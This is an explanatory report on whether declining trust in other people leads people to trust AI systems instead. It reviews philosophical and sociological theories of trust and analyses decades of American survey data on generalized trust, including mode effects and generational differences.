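# Shifting Trust from Other People to AI Systems and Its Social Consequences

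## What the question asks, and what is meant by trust

Researchers have mostly studied trust in other people separately from trust in artificial intelligence (AI). In some countries, above all the United States, fewer people say that most people can be trusted than said so fifty years ago. In the last few years, more than a billion people have begun to consult AI systems such as chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People who have lost trust in each other may be turning to AI systems instead, though this may be false, or true only of some people. If it is true, it could affect how carefully people check what AI systems do and how much they still have to do with one another.

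A traveller leaving a railway station in a city she doesn't know might ask a chatbot the way to her hotel, where twenty years ago she would have asked a passer-by. She may fear that a stranger would mislead her or target her for robbery, she may believe the chatbot knows the streets better than most passers-by, or she may use it for convenience because it is raining and the phone is already in her hand. An observer couldn't tell these reasons apart until something changed. If her battery died, she would readily ask a passer-by if she had only wanted convenience, but she would go back inside to look for a map if she feared strangers. She could also fear strangers without having any faith in the chatbot, because she may consider it a poor guide but still better than a stranger.

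### Trust and reliance

Psychologists mostly start from a definition that grew out of workplace research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. A traveller following directions has more to lose from a wrong turn at midnight with a suitcase than on a free afternoon, so following the same directions takes more trust at midnight.

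Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that lead people to judge someone trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the matter at hand. It does not carry over to other matters, so a skilled analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the truster, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues also include the truster's own general propensity to trust, which matters most before the truster knows anything about the other party.

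Reliance means acting on what a person or system produces, whether or not one trusts it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gave the example of a local shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers who have nowhere else to go keep buying there. They may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they have lost their trust. They are left with assurance, an expectation of good conduct based on incentives or controls rather than on anyone's character. Similarly, the number of people who use chatbots measures reliance, not how many of them trust what they read.

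Scholars disagree about whether a person can trust someone while checking on them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Carolyn McLeod holds that past some threshold, the more one person monitors another, the less she trusts them. Mayer and colleagues define trust in a way that doesn't depend on monitoring. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out this difference. A programmer who reads every line of AI-written code before running it could count as trusting the assistant on Mayer's definition, but hardly at all on McLeod's account.

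It also matters whom a person trusts. When the traveller stops a passer-by, she relies on generalized trust, the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. If she rings a cousin who lives in the city, she relies on particularized trust, which is trust in people one knows, such as family, friends and neighbours. Institutional trust is confidence in organisations such as parliament, the courts or the press, and she would rely on something similar if she went to the tourist office. These kinds of trust can vary independently, so a person may trust everyone on her street but nobody beyond it.

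This report's question arises from a decline in generalized trust, which surveys measure with a standard question that offers two answers, "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful". A decline in that measure is not evidence that people think worse of their colleagues. So an office worker who now asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet, instead of the colleague at the next desk, is not obviously an example of the same change as the traveller, though both have replaced a person with a machine.

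### Trusting a machine

Many philosophers would say that neither of them trusts the chatbot. The argument goes back to Baier, who defines trust as reliance on another's good will, which leaves a person open to betrayal and not just disappointment. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will towards them. On this view, a chatbot that sends the traveller to the wrong end of town has not betrayed her, just as a stopped watch would not have.

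Trust may not require good will, even between people. McLeod reports the objection that we trust strangers without presuming they wish us well. One reply is that we count on a stranger's commitment to common decency instead. That account covers trust in strangers but not in machines, because only a person can hold a commitment.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, considers whether AI can be trusted under three accounts of trust. If trust requires good will, AI doesn't qualify because it has no emotions. If trust requires a party that has duties and can answer for breaching them, AI doesn't qualify because nobody can hold it responsible. AI does qualify if trust is only a calculation that the other party will perform, but Ryan considers this reliance, not trust. Ryan also thinks that calling a machine trustworthy does harm because it draws responsibility away from the people who build and use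 it. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, also defend the strict view. They tie honesty to trust rather than mere reliance, and conclude that the idea of honesty fits only those AI systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons.

One reply, from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, is that trust in a device is really trust in whoever made it. When a phone fails, he argues, its owner feels betrayed by the manufacturer. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, gives two reasons why this account is incomplete. The makers of some machine-learning systems no longer fully understand them, so trusting the makers does not settle whether to trust the system. And a climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope wants to know about the rope's history, not the manufacturer's intentions.

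Nguyen's own view is that trust in objects is a real kind of trust, alongside trust in persons. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it and stop asking whether it will hold, as people do with the ground they walk on. When the ground gives way, they feel something sharper than disappointment, closer to what they feel when their memory fails them. The philosopher Philip Nickel takes a position between these views. According to Viehoff (2023) in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Nickel holds that the user really does trust the system to serve its purpose, but that the designer is to blame if it fails.

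Viehoff notes that a wider account like Nguyen's erases Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance, because Kant's neighbours count as trusting him once they rely on him without thinking about it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) raises a similar objection to "simple trust", a proposal on which trusting a medical AI means planning to rely on it without looking for more information about it, because this also leaves nothing to separate trust from mere reliance. But Viehoff also finds a problem with the strict accounts that their defenders overlook. If machines are not the sort of thing one can trust, people can't describe themselves as distrusting machines either, even though "distrust" is a useful word for them to have.

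Researchers can study what people do without settling the philosophers' question. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, separate that question from whether people approach AI as something to trust, and the evidence is that they do. In one experiment they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". Trust in AI can therefore mean a willingness to be vulnerable to what an AI system says or does.

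The dispute does affect how to read a survey, though. A respondent who says she trusts AI may mean that it is seldom wrong, that it is sincere, that she uses it every day, or that she thinks well of the company behind it. The standard trust question is about how strangers behave, so comparing the two answers may mean comparing a judgement of competence with a judgement of character. Someone can trust a machine more than a person at a particular task without thinking any less of that person.

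Low trust also differs from distrust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire that researchers most often use to measure trust in AI. They showed 1,485 participants trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems in operation and asked for ratings. The questionnaire's designers meant it to measure a single scale from distrust to trust, but the answers fitted two separate dimensions better. This matters for the claim that people turn to machines because they distrust other people, since a respondent with little trust in strangers may simply have no view of them.

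Attitudes also do not reliably match behaviour. In a cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues describe, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they changed their judgements by about as much after advice from an AI as after advice from a human. A survey of their attitudes alone would have understated how much they followed the AI's advice.

Trusting "AI" can mean trusting a system's answers, trusting it to act on one's behalf, or trusting the company that makes it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue that a claim to trust an AI is incomplete unless it specifies what the person trusts the system to do. Baier had made the same point about people, describing trust as a relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. When the traveller takes an answer from a chatbot, she risks a false belief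 and perhaps an hour of walking, but she can still check a map. If she lets the system book and pay for a hotel, she entrusts it with money and some discretion, and it could use that discretion badly even if its skill is beyond doubt. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. Trusting the company may mean entrusting it with a record of everything she has asked. She could without contradiction rate the answers highly, refuse to give the system access to her bank account, and consider the company dangerous.

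### Three hypotheses and a fourth possibility

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) distinguishes two ways that trust in people and institutions might shape opinion of AI. Some people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to steer it. Others may welcome it because they see existing institutions as corrupt, biased or ineffective, and imagine AI as a better alternative. The first idea is the stewardship hypothesis, that people trust AI when they trust the institutions that govern it. The second is part of the broader substitution hypothesis, that distrust of people, whether officials or strangers, leads to more trust in AI. The two hypotheses make opposite predictions about someone who believes that judges take bribes. She should view an AI judge more favorably if substitution is right, but suspect it too if stewardship is right, because the people she distrusts will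 be running it.

The common-disposition hypothesis is the claim that trusting people tend to trust everything more, including AI. It follows naturally from the propensity to trust in Mayer's model. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 in England between people's propensity to trust other humans and to trust automation, which means the two measures share about a fifth of their variation. The correlations in Germany and Singapore were weaker. These results count against the simplest form of substitution, in which the correlation would be negative, but they concern automation in general, not chatbots. Some of the correlation may come from respondents who agree with any statement they are shown.

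Finally, the two kinds of trust may be unrelated. People would then base their trust in AI on how well it works and how familiar they are with it, and their trust in strangers on how strangers have treated them.

| | Over time | Between countries | Between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Trust in AI rises after trust in people falls | Trust in AI is higher where people trust each other less | People who distrust others trust AI more |
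| Stewardship | Trust in AI follows confidence in the institutions that govern it, up or down | Trust in AI is higher where people have confidence in those institutions | People with confidence in institutions trust AI more, whatever they think of strangers |
| Common disposition | Trust in people and trust in AI rise and fall together | Countries with high generalized trust also trust AI more | Trusting people trust AI more, above all before they have used it much |
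| No relation | Trust in AI follows its performance and spread, whatever happens to trust in people | No pattern among countries with similar wealth and AI use | A correlation near zero |

Comparisons between individuals and comparisons between countries can give different results. Within every country, people who trust others more might also trust AI more, even while the countries with the least generalized trust report the most trust in AI because of differences in wealth or age that have nothing to do with substitution. A comparison of countries therefore cannot establish a claim about individuals. Substitution is a claim about change within one person, so the most direct evidence would come from studies that follow the same people for years, or that alter their trust in others experimentally and measure whether their trust in AI changes.

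The time column is weaker evidence than it looks. Chatbots cannot have caused a fall in generalized trust that began decades before they existed, and many other things have also risen since they appeared, so timing alone cannot show what caused a change. Another reason stewardship and common disposition are hard to tell apart is that people who trust strangers may also have confidence in institutions. To separate the two, researchers can compare people who trust strangers equally but differ in their trust in regulators.

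Even a correlation of zero would be ambiguous, because substitution might hold for some people and a common disposition for others, and the two could cancel out. A large sample does not resolve this ambiguity if the survey asks the wrong questions. Flanders and Nungsari had answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries but say they cannot identify either stewardship or substitution, because the survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, not whether respondents would want it to replace a particular institution.

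## Theories of why trust moves from persons to systems

Sociologists wrote about trust moving from persons to systems long before chatbots existed, and their favourite example was money. A shopkeeper can accept a banknote from a customer she will never see again without judging his character, because she expects the next person to accept it from her. In a history of the distinction between personal and system trust, Morgner traces it to Georg Simmel and Niklas Luhmann. Later theorists disagree about what happens to the shopkeeper's view of people once she can do business without judging their character.

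### Systems in place of acquaintance

In *Trust and Power*, Luhmann explains trust as a response to complexity, since other people can act in more ways than anyone could prepare for. A person who trusts ignores most of those possibilities and can get on with daily life. The alternative, Luhmann writes, is chaos and paralysing fear. She can base her trust in people she knows on what she knows about them. In a large society she depends on too many people to know them all, so she comes to trust that systems such as money, law and science will keep working, whoever runs them. This system trust is easy to acquire, since every successful purchase confirms her trust in money, but she has almost no way to check whether a system deserves it.

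Luhmann later distinguished confidence from trust in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (1988). Someone has confidence when she doesn't consider the alternatives, as when she goes for a walk without planning for a car to leave the road and hit her. She trusts when she takes a risk she could have declined, such as leaving her child with a babysitter. If the car hits her, she blames the driver, but if the babysitter turns out badly, she also regrets her own choice. The same act can involve either attitude, since she may see a visit to the doctor as a risk she chose to run or simply as what one does when ill. Taking part in an economy requires confidence because nobody can really opt out, while choosing which company to invest in requires trust.

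Luhmann denies that trust in people and confidence in systems are zero-sum, and thinks that complex societies may need more of both. Courts that reliably protect property, for instance, make it safer to trust a business partner. Losing one can also reduce the other. In his example, wealthy Brazilians put their money into superfluous apartment buildings for other wealthy Brazilians instead of into industry, which gave everyone more reason to doubt the economy. If Luhmann is right, people who lose trust in each other will tend to lose confidence in systems as well, which is hard to reconcile with the substitution hypothesis. But he also thinks that trust and confidence can replace each other to a certain extent, which leaves some room for the hypothesis.

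In *Production of Trust*, the American sociologist Lynne Zucker (1985) distinguishes three sources of trust: past dealings with the same party, a shared background such as family or ethnicity, and formal institutions, such as a professional licence or a bank that stands between buyer and seller. Between 1840 and 1920, immigration and internal migration in the United States brought together people who had no past dealings or shared background. On Zucker's account, licensing, regulation and financial intermediaries developed to provide the trust that was missing.

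Zucker's account resembles the substitution hypothesis, but it doesn't require people to think worse of others than before. A Chicago merchant who asked for a bank's guarantee may have had the same opinion of human nature as his grandfather but known less about the man he was dealing with. Zucker and Darby later tested a version of this idea in *Social Construction of Trust to Protect Ideas and Data in Space Science*, using interviews about research collaborations. Scientists set up fewer new institutions when they already had more to build on, and more when they had a greater need for trust. Scientists guarding data from their rivals are an unusual group, but the result fits the idea that people build institutions when personal acquaintance isn't enough to support trust.

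### Access points

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens paid more attention to what dealing with a system is like. *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) uses the term "abstract systems" for money and similar tokens and for bodies of expert knowledge such as medicine or aviation. Trust in these systems is faceless, because people know little about how they work. But people usually meet someone who represents the system, such as a doctor or an airline's cabin crew, and Giddens calls these meetings access points. Passengers know that their safety depends on a system far larger than the crew, but Giddens thinks the crew's deliberate calm and cheerfulness probably reassures them as much as any number of safety statistics.

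A system can lose trust at its access points as well as gain it, because meeting its staff there reminds people that fallible humans operate it. Professionals therefore keep much of their work out of sight. Patients would trust a hospital less if they knew about every mistake its staff made on the wards. Someone whose heating engineers keep failing to fix the boiler may learn to do it herself, but leaving a whole system is much harder. A person who objects to fluoride can drink bottled water, but hardly anyone refuses piped water altogether.

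Giddens attributes trust in things people don't understand partly to schooling. Children learn science as a set of certainties, and few study it long enough to reach the disputes. He attributes much of the remaining trust to a lack of alternatives. The resulting attitude is much weaker than faith. He calls it a "bargain with modernity", in which people mix deference with scepticism and get on with their lives.

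Abstract systems offer reliability, but not the mutuality or intimacy that people get from trusting a person. When a system fails someone, the only answer available is statistical. A patient whose treatment has failed, for example, can find out how often it fails, which is little comfort. Giddens therefore thinks that people keep a strong need for others to trust. He rejects the view that impersonal systems simply shrink personal life, and argues that people now have to work at friendship and love by opening up to each other, because kinship and the village no longer provide them automatically. If he is right, the growth of these systems changes what people want from those close to them, but doesn't necessarily reduce trust.

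### Trust and assurance in the United States and Japan

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi was less optimistic. In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994) distinguish trust from assurance, which is all that the customers in Baier's poisoned shop had left. They define trust as a bias towards thinking well of a partner when information about that partner is incomplete.

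Surveys have found Americans more trusting than Japanese, although many observers took Japan for a trusting society because of the harmony and cooperation they saw in its business relations. Yamagishi's *Cross-societal experimentation on trust* cites representative samples in which 47% of 1,571 Americans, but only 26% of 2,032 Japanese, said that people can be trusted rather than that it is always best to be on your guard. Similarly, 47% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese said that people mostly try to be helpful. The 1994 survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans, though not nationally representative, also found the Americans more trusting. Its Japanese respondents saw more use than the Americans did in dealing with others through personal relations.

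The explanation is that a lasting relationship gives both sides a reason to behave well, but it also keeps them from considering better offers elsewhere. In a 1994 experiment by Peter Kollock, described by Cheshire and Cook (2004), some traders learned the true value of the goods only after negotiations had ended. They tended to return to partners who had been honest with them, even when untested partners might have been more profitable. People who trust strangers can risk leaving a familiar partner, but they have little occasion to do so in a society of closed and lasting relationships. Yamagishi (2011), in *In Search of a Foundation for an Open Society*, concludes that collectivist societies produce assurance and destroy trust.

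Experiments support parts of this. Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe, in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, found that uncertainty led people to form committed relations, and that people with high general trust formed them less often. In an experiment with 48 American groups of four, Yamagishi found that Americans trusted and cooperated more than Japanese players had when there was no system for punishing free riders. Contrary to his prediction, the two nationalities did not differ in their contributions towards setting up such a system. Kuwabara, Willer and colleagues (2007), in *Culture, Identity, and Structure in Social Exchange*, ran an experiment over the internet with participants in both countries. Their results supported an effect of relationship structure more than a cultural difference in trust, which weakens the contrast between the two nations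 more than the contrast between the two kinds of relationship.

### When it pays to rely on a stranger

Suppose a buyer finds a second-hand bicycle online. The seller, a stranger, wants 80 for it, and it is worth 100 to her. She gains G = 20 if he is honest and loses L = 80 if he takes the money and sends nothing. If she puts the chance that he is honest at p, the purchase pays on average when

pG > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L/(G + L).

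The threshold is 80/100, or 0.8. She puts the chance that the seller won't cheat at 0.6, so she doesn't buy. Then she finds the same bicycle on a platform that refunds 60 of the 80 if the seller cheats. This cuts her possible loss to 20 and lowers the threshold to 20/40, or 0.5, so she buys, even though her opinion of strangers hasn't changed.

She has come to rely on people more because the platform gives her assurance, though anyone who counted her purchases might conclude that she trusts them more. Luhmann would say that trust is no longer involved at all. He holds that it arises only where the possible damage (L) is greater than the advantage (G), because otherwise people just calculate. The threshold is above one half exactly when L is larger than G, and the refund has made them equal, so his condition for trust is not met.

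People may not decide this way. In *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, Frederiksen interviewed people about trusting and found that trust and risk are better seen as different ways of handling uncertainty than as parts of the same decision. The arithmetic fits buying from a stranger better than giving a neighbour a spare key, when a person probably has no p in mind.

It also shows how undue pessimism can last. Suppose nine in ten sellers are honest. Without any refund, the buyer would gain 10 per purchase on average (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80). But because she believes the figure is 0.6, she never buys and so never learns that she is wrong. A man who overrates strangers soon buys, loses his money and lowers his estimate. Experience therefore corrects too much trust more reliably than too little. In a series of experiments in Japan, people with high general trust were more alert than others to signs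 of untrustworthiness and predicted other players' choices more accurately, possibly because they had had more practice.

The refund lets the buyer gather the missing evidence. Suppose she holds her estimate of 0.6 about as firmly as if she had dealt with ten strangers and found six honest. After twenty purchases, eighteen from honest sellers, her tally is 24 out of 30, or 0.8, and she is almost ready to buy without a refund. So assurance could lead to encounters from which people learn that others are better than they feared. But it could also have the opposite effect, because a buyer covered by the platform no longer needs to judge sellers and may stop trying, and she may credit the platform when they behave well.

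Which of these happens should depend on how the platform works. If it refunds buyers with its own money and doesn't punish sellers who cheat, a seller's honesty is good evidence of their character. If it expels cheats, every seller has a reason to be honest, so a buyer learns little from twenty good purchases about how strangers behave when nobody is watching. Many platforms both pay refunds and expel cheats.

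The evidence is mixed. James Walker and Elinor Ostrom, in a chapter of *Whom Can We Trust?*, report that government or market incentives to use shared resources efficiently sometimes hinder efforts to build trust. Some experimenters have also argued that punishment systems erode trust among players, because players attribute each other's cooperation to the punishment. Players who had already seen each other cooperate without punishment would have less reason to think this.

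The introduction to the same volume makes the hopeful case that a reliable and neutral state lets people begin with small risks while they learn about each other, and insures them if their trust fails. Cook, Yamagishi and colleagues, in *Trust Building via Risk Taking*, also argue that people build trust by taking risks. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, in *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship*, changed the game so that players could also show how much they trusted an ongoing partner. Average cooperation sometimes reached about 95%, higher than in the standard game. But these players kept the same partner, unlike most people who buy from strangers.

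Japan supports the pessimistic prediction less than it appears to, because assurance there came from long relationships that excluded strangers, whereas refunds encourage people to deal with strangers. Yamagishi's argument applies best to people who could deal with someone new but keep returning to a partner they already know.

### Cooperation without trust

Cook, Hardin and Levi argue in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that a society can function well without trust, so its decline might not matter much. In their narrow sense of the word, one person trusts another when she thinks he has an interest in looking after her interests, typically because he wants their relationship to continue. Nobody can have that sort of relationship with most of her fellow citizens, so most of the cooperation in a large society must depend on something else.

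Cook and her co-authors describe several arrangements that let people cooperate without trusting each other. People in a small town keep agreements to protect their reputations, courts enforce contracts between firms that have no faith in each other, and an employer who monitors her staff can give them large responsibilities without trusting them. *Whom Can We Trust?* adds the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean, who dealt over long distances under shared rules and stood to lose friends and status as well as income if they cheated. Distrust can even help, because it moves people to build safeguards. Cook and her co-authors credit the checks and balances of the American constitution to the founders' strong distrust of government.

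Cook, Hardin and Levi are arguing partly against the political scientist Robert Putnam, who holds that clubs, choirs and bowling leagues sustain the trust on which good government depends. They accept that there is some evidence that government tends to be more effective where such associations are common, but they deny that anyone has shown a clear causal link. They think a fair and competent state does more to bring about cooperation.

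Putnam in effect replies that safeguards cost money. In *Bowling Alone*, he compares a society where people do favours without expecting a specific return to a money economy, and a distrustful society to a barter economy. In The American Interest's *Bowling with Robert Putnam* (2008), he says that members of a dense network tend to do things for one another because they expect some later return. People who need a contract and a lawyer for every exchange will make fewer exchanges. Even the economist Oliver Williamson, in an endorsement of *Cooperation Without Trust?*, calls it uncontested that cooperation varies with the general level of trust.

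In *The Social Control Of Impersonal Trust* (1987), the sociologist Susan Shapiro raises a different difficulty, that auditors, regulators and other guardians are themselves people whom the public has to trust. When a guardian fails, the usual response is to appoint another above it, so trying to do without trust ends up requiring more of it. Cook and her colleagues can answer that guardians may watch each other, as branches of government do. But *Whom Can We Trust?* concedes that deep and widespread distrust of government can undermine the institutions that are supposed to make trust unnecessary.

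The bicycle example shows that each side is partly right. Suppose the platform pays the refunds itself. If nine in ten sellers are honest, it pays out an average of 6 per purchase. If only six in ten are, it pays out 24, which is more than the buyer gains from an honest sale, so she would not agree to a fee high enough to cover it. The platform can therefore afford to protect buyers only where most sellers would have been honest anyway. But it depends on sellers being trustworthy, whether or not buyers believe they are, so Cook, Hardin and Levi can accept this calculation and still hold that a decline in people's stated trust is no cause for alarm. The decline would be a cause for alarm if people who expect others to cheat start to cheat themselves.

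### Whether AI differs from banks and rating platforms

An AI system has much in common with the systems Luhmann and Giddens described. A large organisation runs it, most of its users don't know how it works, and they come to rely on it because it has worked before. Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence also applies. A traveller who consults a chatbot instead of a passer-by is trusting it, because she has chosen to do so and may regret her choice. A loan applicant whose bank assesses her with AI has no such choice, so she can only have confidence in the system or lack it.

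Assurance, however, explains trust in chatbots less well than trust in banks. Governments commonly guarantee bank deposits, and platforms refund purchases, but a person who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer usually bears the loss (L in the example) herself. She uses the chatbot because her loss would be small, because she thinks it is likely to be right, or because she hasn't thought about it.

Unlike earlier systems, AI can hold a conversation. At a bank, a person stands between the customer and the system, whereas a chatbot is both the system and its access point. A patient can ask it why her treatment failed and get a reply about her own case, so systems no longer answer back only statistically. Giddens made an exception for traditional religions, whose personalised figures allowed believers to transfer trust in persons directly. A chatbot with a name and a friendly manner may allow something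 similar, whether or not the relationship is mutual. It also removes the reminder of human fallibility that a nervous doctor or a flustered clerk would give, because it can be just as composed when it is wrong as when it is right.

A bank's guarantee lowers L but leaves the customer to estimate p herself. A rating platform helps her estimate p, but its evidence comes from earlier buyers who took the risk. An AI system can estimate p for her from a seller's messages. If it correctly puts a seller at 0.9, she can buy from him without the promise of a refund, so accurate estimates could lead to purchases that her pessimism had ruled out. But she would be handing over the job of judging whom to trust, the skill at which the high trusters in Japan excelled. The missing-feedback problem could also spread from one buyer to a whole market. If thousands of buyers consult the same system and it wrongly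 gives a seller a low p, nobody buys from him, so no purchase can show that the estimate was wrong.

The computer scientist Kuipers argues that all human and AI decision-makers must use simplified models of the world, and that a poorly formulated model can do unusual harm to trust and cooperation. The threshold formula could become such a model if an AI adviser applied it to one purchase at a time. The formula includes the money at stake but not what the buyer would learn about strangers, so the advice to a pessimist would always be to stay at home.

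For trust between people, the largest difference between AI and systems such as banks and rating platforms may be that AI can make the encounter unnecessary. Banks and rating platforms exist so that strangers can deal with each other, and the hopeful prediction about assurance depends on their doing so. A chatbot that gives directions replaces asking a passer-by. Printed maps did that too, but they couldn't recommend a restaurant that would suit a tired child or explain a letter from the landlord. A traveller who finds her hotel with a chatbot's help has no reason to change her opinion of the people she walked past.

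## Fifty years of surveys on trust in other people

Surveys recorded what people think of strangers long before chatbots were widely used. The longest regular American series comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972.

### The American decline

When asked the standard trust question in 1972, 46% of American adults said that most people can be trusted. By 2018, 34% did, according to *Americans’ Trust in One Another*, by Silver, Keeter and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2025). Pew got 34% again when it asked 36,908 people the same question in 2023 and 2024.

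Most of the fall came after the mid-1980s. Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an anonymous analysis of the GSS data, puts trust at 49% in 1984, slightly higher than in 1972. Trust then fell through the 1990s and has stayed below 35% since the early 2000s.

The sociologist Lane Kenworthy (2025), in *Trust*, dates the steepest drop earlier, between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. But the book's figures for the years before 1972 come from a different, yes-or-no question about whether most people can be trusted. Answering no is harsher than saying you can't be too careful, so fewer people would do it. Some of the early drop, and perhaps most of it, may therefore result from the change of question.

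### Why recent figures disagree

Some accounts say that trust has since fallen to about 25%. *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys*, by NORC's own methodologists (Sparkman, Wells and colleagues, 2024), reports 26.2% for 2022, but only among people who answered an interviewer. The 2024 figure of 24.8% comes from Well-Being in America's analysis and deserves less weight. Both are well below Pew's 34%, probably because of how the surveys were done.

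Until 2018 GSS interviewers collected most answers in person. The pandemic forced the survey onto the web in 2021. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment NORC ran in 2022. NORC sent interviewers to some households first and offered the web survey to those who didn't respond, and it reversed the order for the other households. About half responded in each group, and the two full samples gave similar results. But the people who answered on the web when NORC offered it first were more often white, married and college-educated than those who answered an interviewer in the other group.

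The groups more likely to answer online are also more trusting. In Pew's survey, 40% of white Americans said most people can be trusted, compared with 21% of Black Americans. So did 44% of people with a bachelor's degree, compared with about a quarter of those with no more than a high school education. So when the GSS let people answer online in 2022, it probably drew trusting people away from the interviews, and the level of trust measured in interviews would have dropped even if nobody had changed their mind.

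The answer options matter even more. Interviewers don't offer "it depends" but record it if a respondent volunteers it. A web page must either show that answer or omit it, so NORC randomly assigned web respondents to one version or the other. In 2022, 31.6% chose the trusting answer when the page showed two options, and 16.6% when it also showed "it depends". The share choosing the cautious answer fell proportionally less, from 68.4% to 44.0%. Many people who pick "most people can be trusted" evidently do so without much conviction.

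| Survey | Alternatives to the trusting answer | Trusting |
|---|---|---|
| GSS 2018, interviews | Can't be too careful; "it depends" if volunteered | 33.9% |
| GSS 2022, interviews | Can't be too careful; "it depends" if volunteered | 26.2% |
| GSS 2022, web | Can't be too careful | 31.6% |
| GSS 2022, web | Can't be too careful; "it depends" | 16.6% |
| Pew 2023–24, mostly web and paper | Can't be too careful | 34% |
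| Pew, February 2025 | Most people can't be trusted | 55% |
| Marquette 2025 | Most people can't be trusted | 51% |

Pew's survey most resembles the two-option web version of the GSS. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* reports that 25,250 respondents answered online, 10,733 on paper and only 925 by phone. For the two-option web version of the GSS in 2024, *trustnv* lists 217 trusting answers and 413 cautious ones. Without weighting, 34% of those answers were trusting, the same as Pew's figure.

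Sampling may explain some of the rest. Only 20% of the people Pew approached took part, against about half for the GSS, and people who are wary of strangers may be more likely to ignore a pollster's letter. If so, Pew's 34% is a little high.

Trust may still have fallen after 2018. If every web respondent in 2022 had seen two options, roughly 29% of the whole GSS sample would have been trusting, about five points below 2018. This crude estimate assumes that people answer the same way online as they do to an interviewer. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* gives reason to doubt that. It reweighted the interview and web groups to match on demographics and compared their answers to 143 attitude questions with results from 2016–2018. The interview answers were closer to the earlier results on 70% of the questions. Trust looks like an exception in NORC's published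 figures, where the web result of 31.6% is closer to the 2018 result of 33.9% than the interview result of 26.2% is.

Surveys that kept the same wording show little change. Pew finds trust flat or slightly up since 2018 on three different questions. On one of them, 52% were trusting in 2018 and 55% in early 2025. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026), which uses almost the same wording, found 55% in 2021, 51% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. A four-answer version of the GSS question, *cantrust*, shows a slight fall in raw counts, from 41% trusting in 2018 to 37% in 2024, but it went through the same switch to the web. A real fall to 25% looks unlikely, though a fall of a few points is possible.

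Judging by the 20-point gap between questions, around a fifth of Americans seem to think both that most people can be trusted and that you can't be too careful. These beliefs are compatible, as with the bicycle buyer who thought most sellers were honest and still wouldn't risk her money without a refund.

### Generations

Older Americans are more trusting than younger ones. In Pew's survey, 44% of people aged 65 and over said most people can be trusted, compared with 26% of those under 30. A single survey can't show whether people become more trusting as they age, in which case the young will catch up, or whether each generation keeps the outlook it grew up with.

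To separate the two, researchers follow people born in the same years through successive surveys. Silver and colleagues report that, at every age, Americans born more recently are less trusting than those born in earlier decades were. As the older generations die, the national average falls even if nobody changes their mind, a process called cohort replacement.

Cohort replacement could account for all of the decline in the GSS average, which fell by about four points a decade. Suppose that over ten years, 15% of the adult population dies and an equal number of new adults take their place. If 77% of the first group were trusting and 35% of the second are, as Marquette found in 2026 for its oldest and youngest cohorts, the average falls by 0.15 × (77 − 35), or about six points. This is more than the actual decline, which leaves some room for people to gain trust as they grow older.

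Marquette's figures show both things happening:

| Born | Trusting in 2021 | Trusting in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1960 | 72% | 77% |
| 1960s | 60% | 63% |
| 1970s | 59% | 55% |
| 1980s | 46% | 45% |
| 1990s | 40% | 43% |
| 2000s | 23% | 35% |

Trust in the youngest group rose twelve points in five years. Some of the rise may be due to a change in the group's membership, which in 2021 included only people aged about 18 to 21. But each cohort is still less trusting than the one before it.

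Pew also asked the same 4,451 people this question twice, in March 2020, just after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and in February 2025. Nearly three-quarters gave the same answer both times, while 14% went from distrust to trust and 11% went the other way. People who had said they didn't live comfortably were more likely to lose trust. Some of the switching must be noise from people near the borderline who might answer differently on another day.

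The panel's net gain of three points is consistent with a flat national average because the panel doesn't capture cohort replacement. It excludes anyone who died before 2025 or was still a child in 2020. The people who stayed in the population became slightly more trusting, while less trusting young adults replaced the old people who died.

Most of the decline comes from less trusting generations replacing more trusting ones, rather than from individuals losing trust. This complicates the idea that people who have lost trust in each other are turning to machines. A 22-year-old who asks a chatbot for directions may never have trusted passers-by much, and her grandmother may still trust them as much as she ever did. If people are substituting AI for other people, this would mostly appear as a difference between generations, and the young differ from the old in many other ways that affect how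 they use AI.

### Other countries

Pew surveyed 14 high-income countries in 2020 and found that Americans' trust in other people was about average. Americans were less trusting than the Danes, Dutch and Swedes but more trusting than the French, Italians and Spanish.

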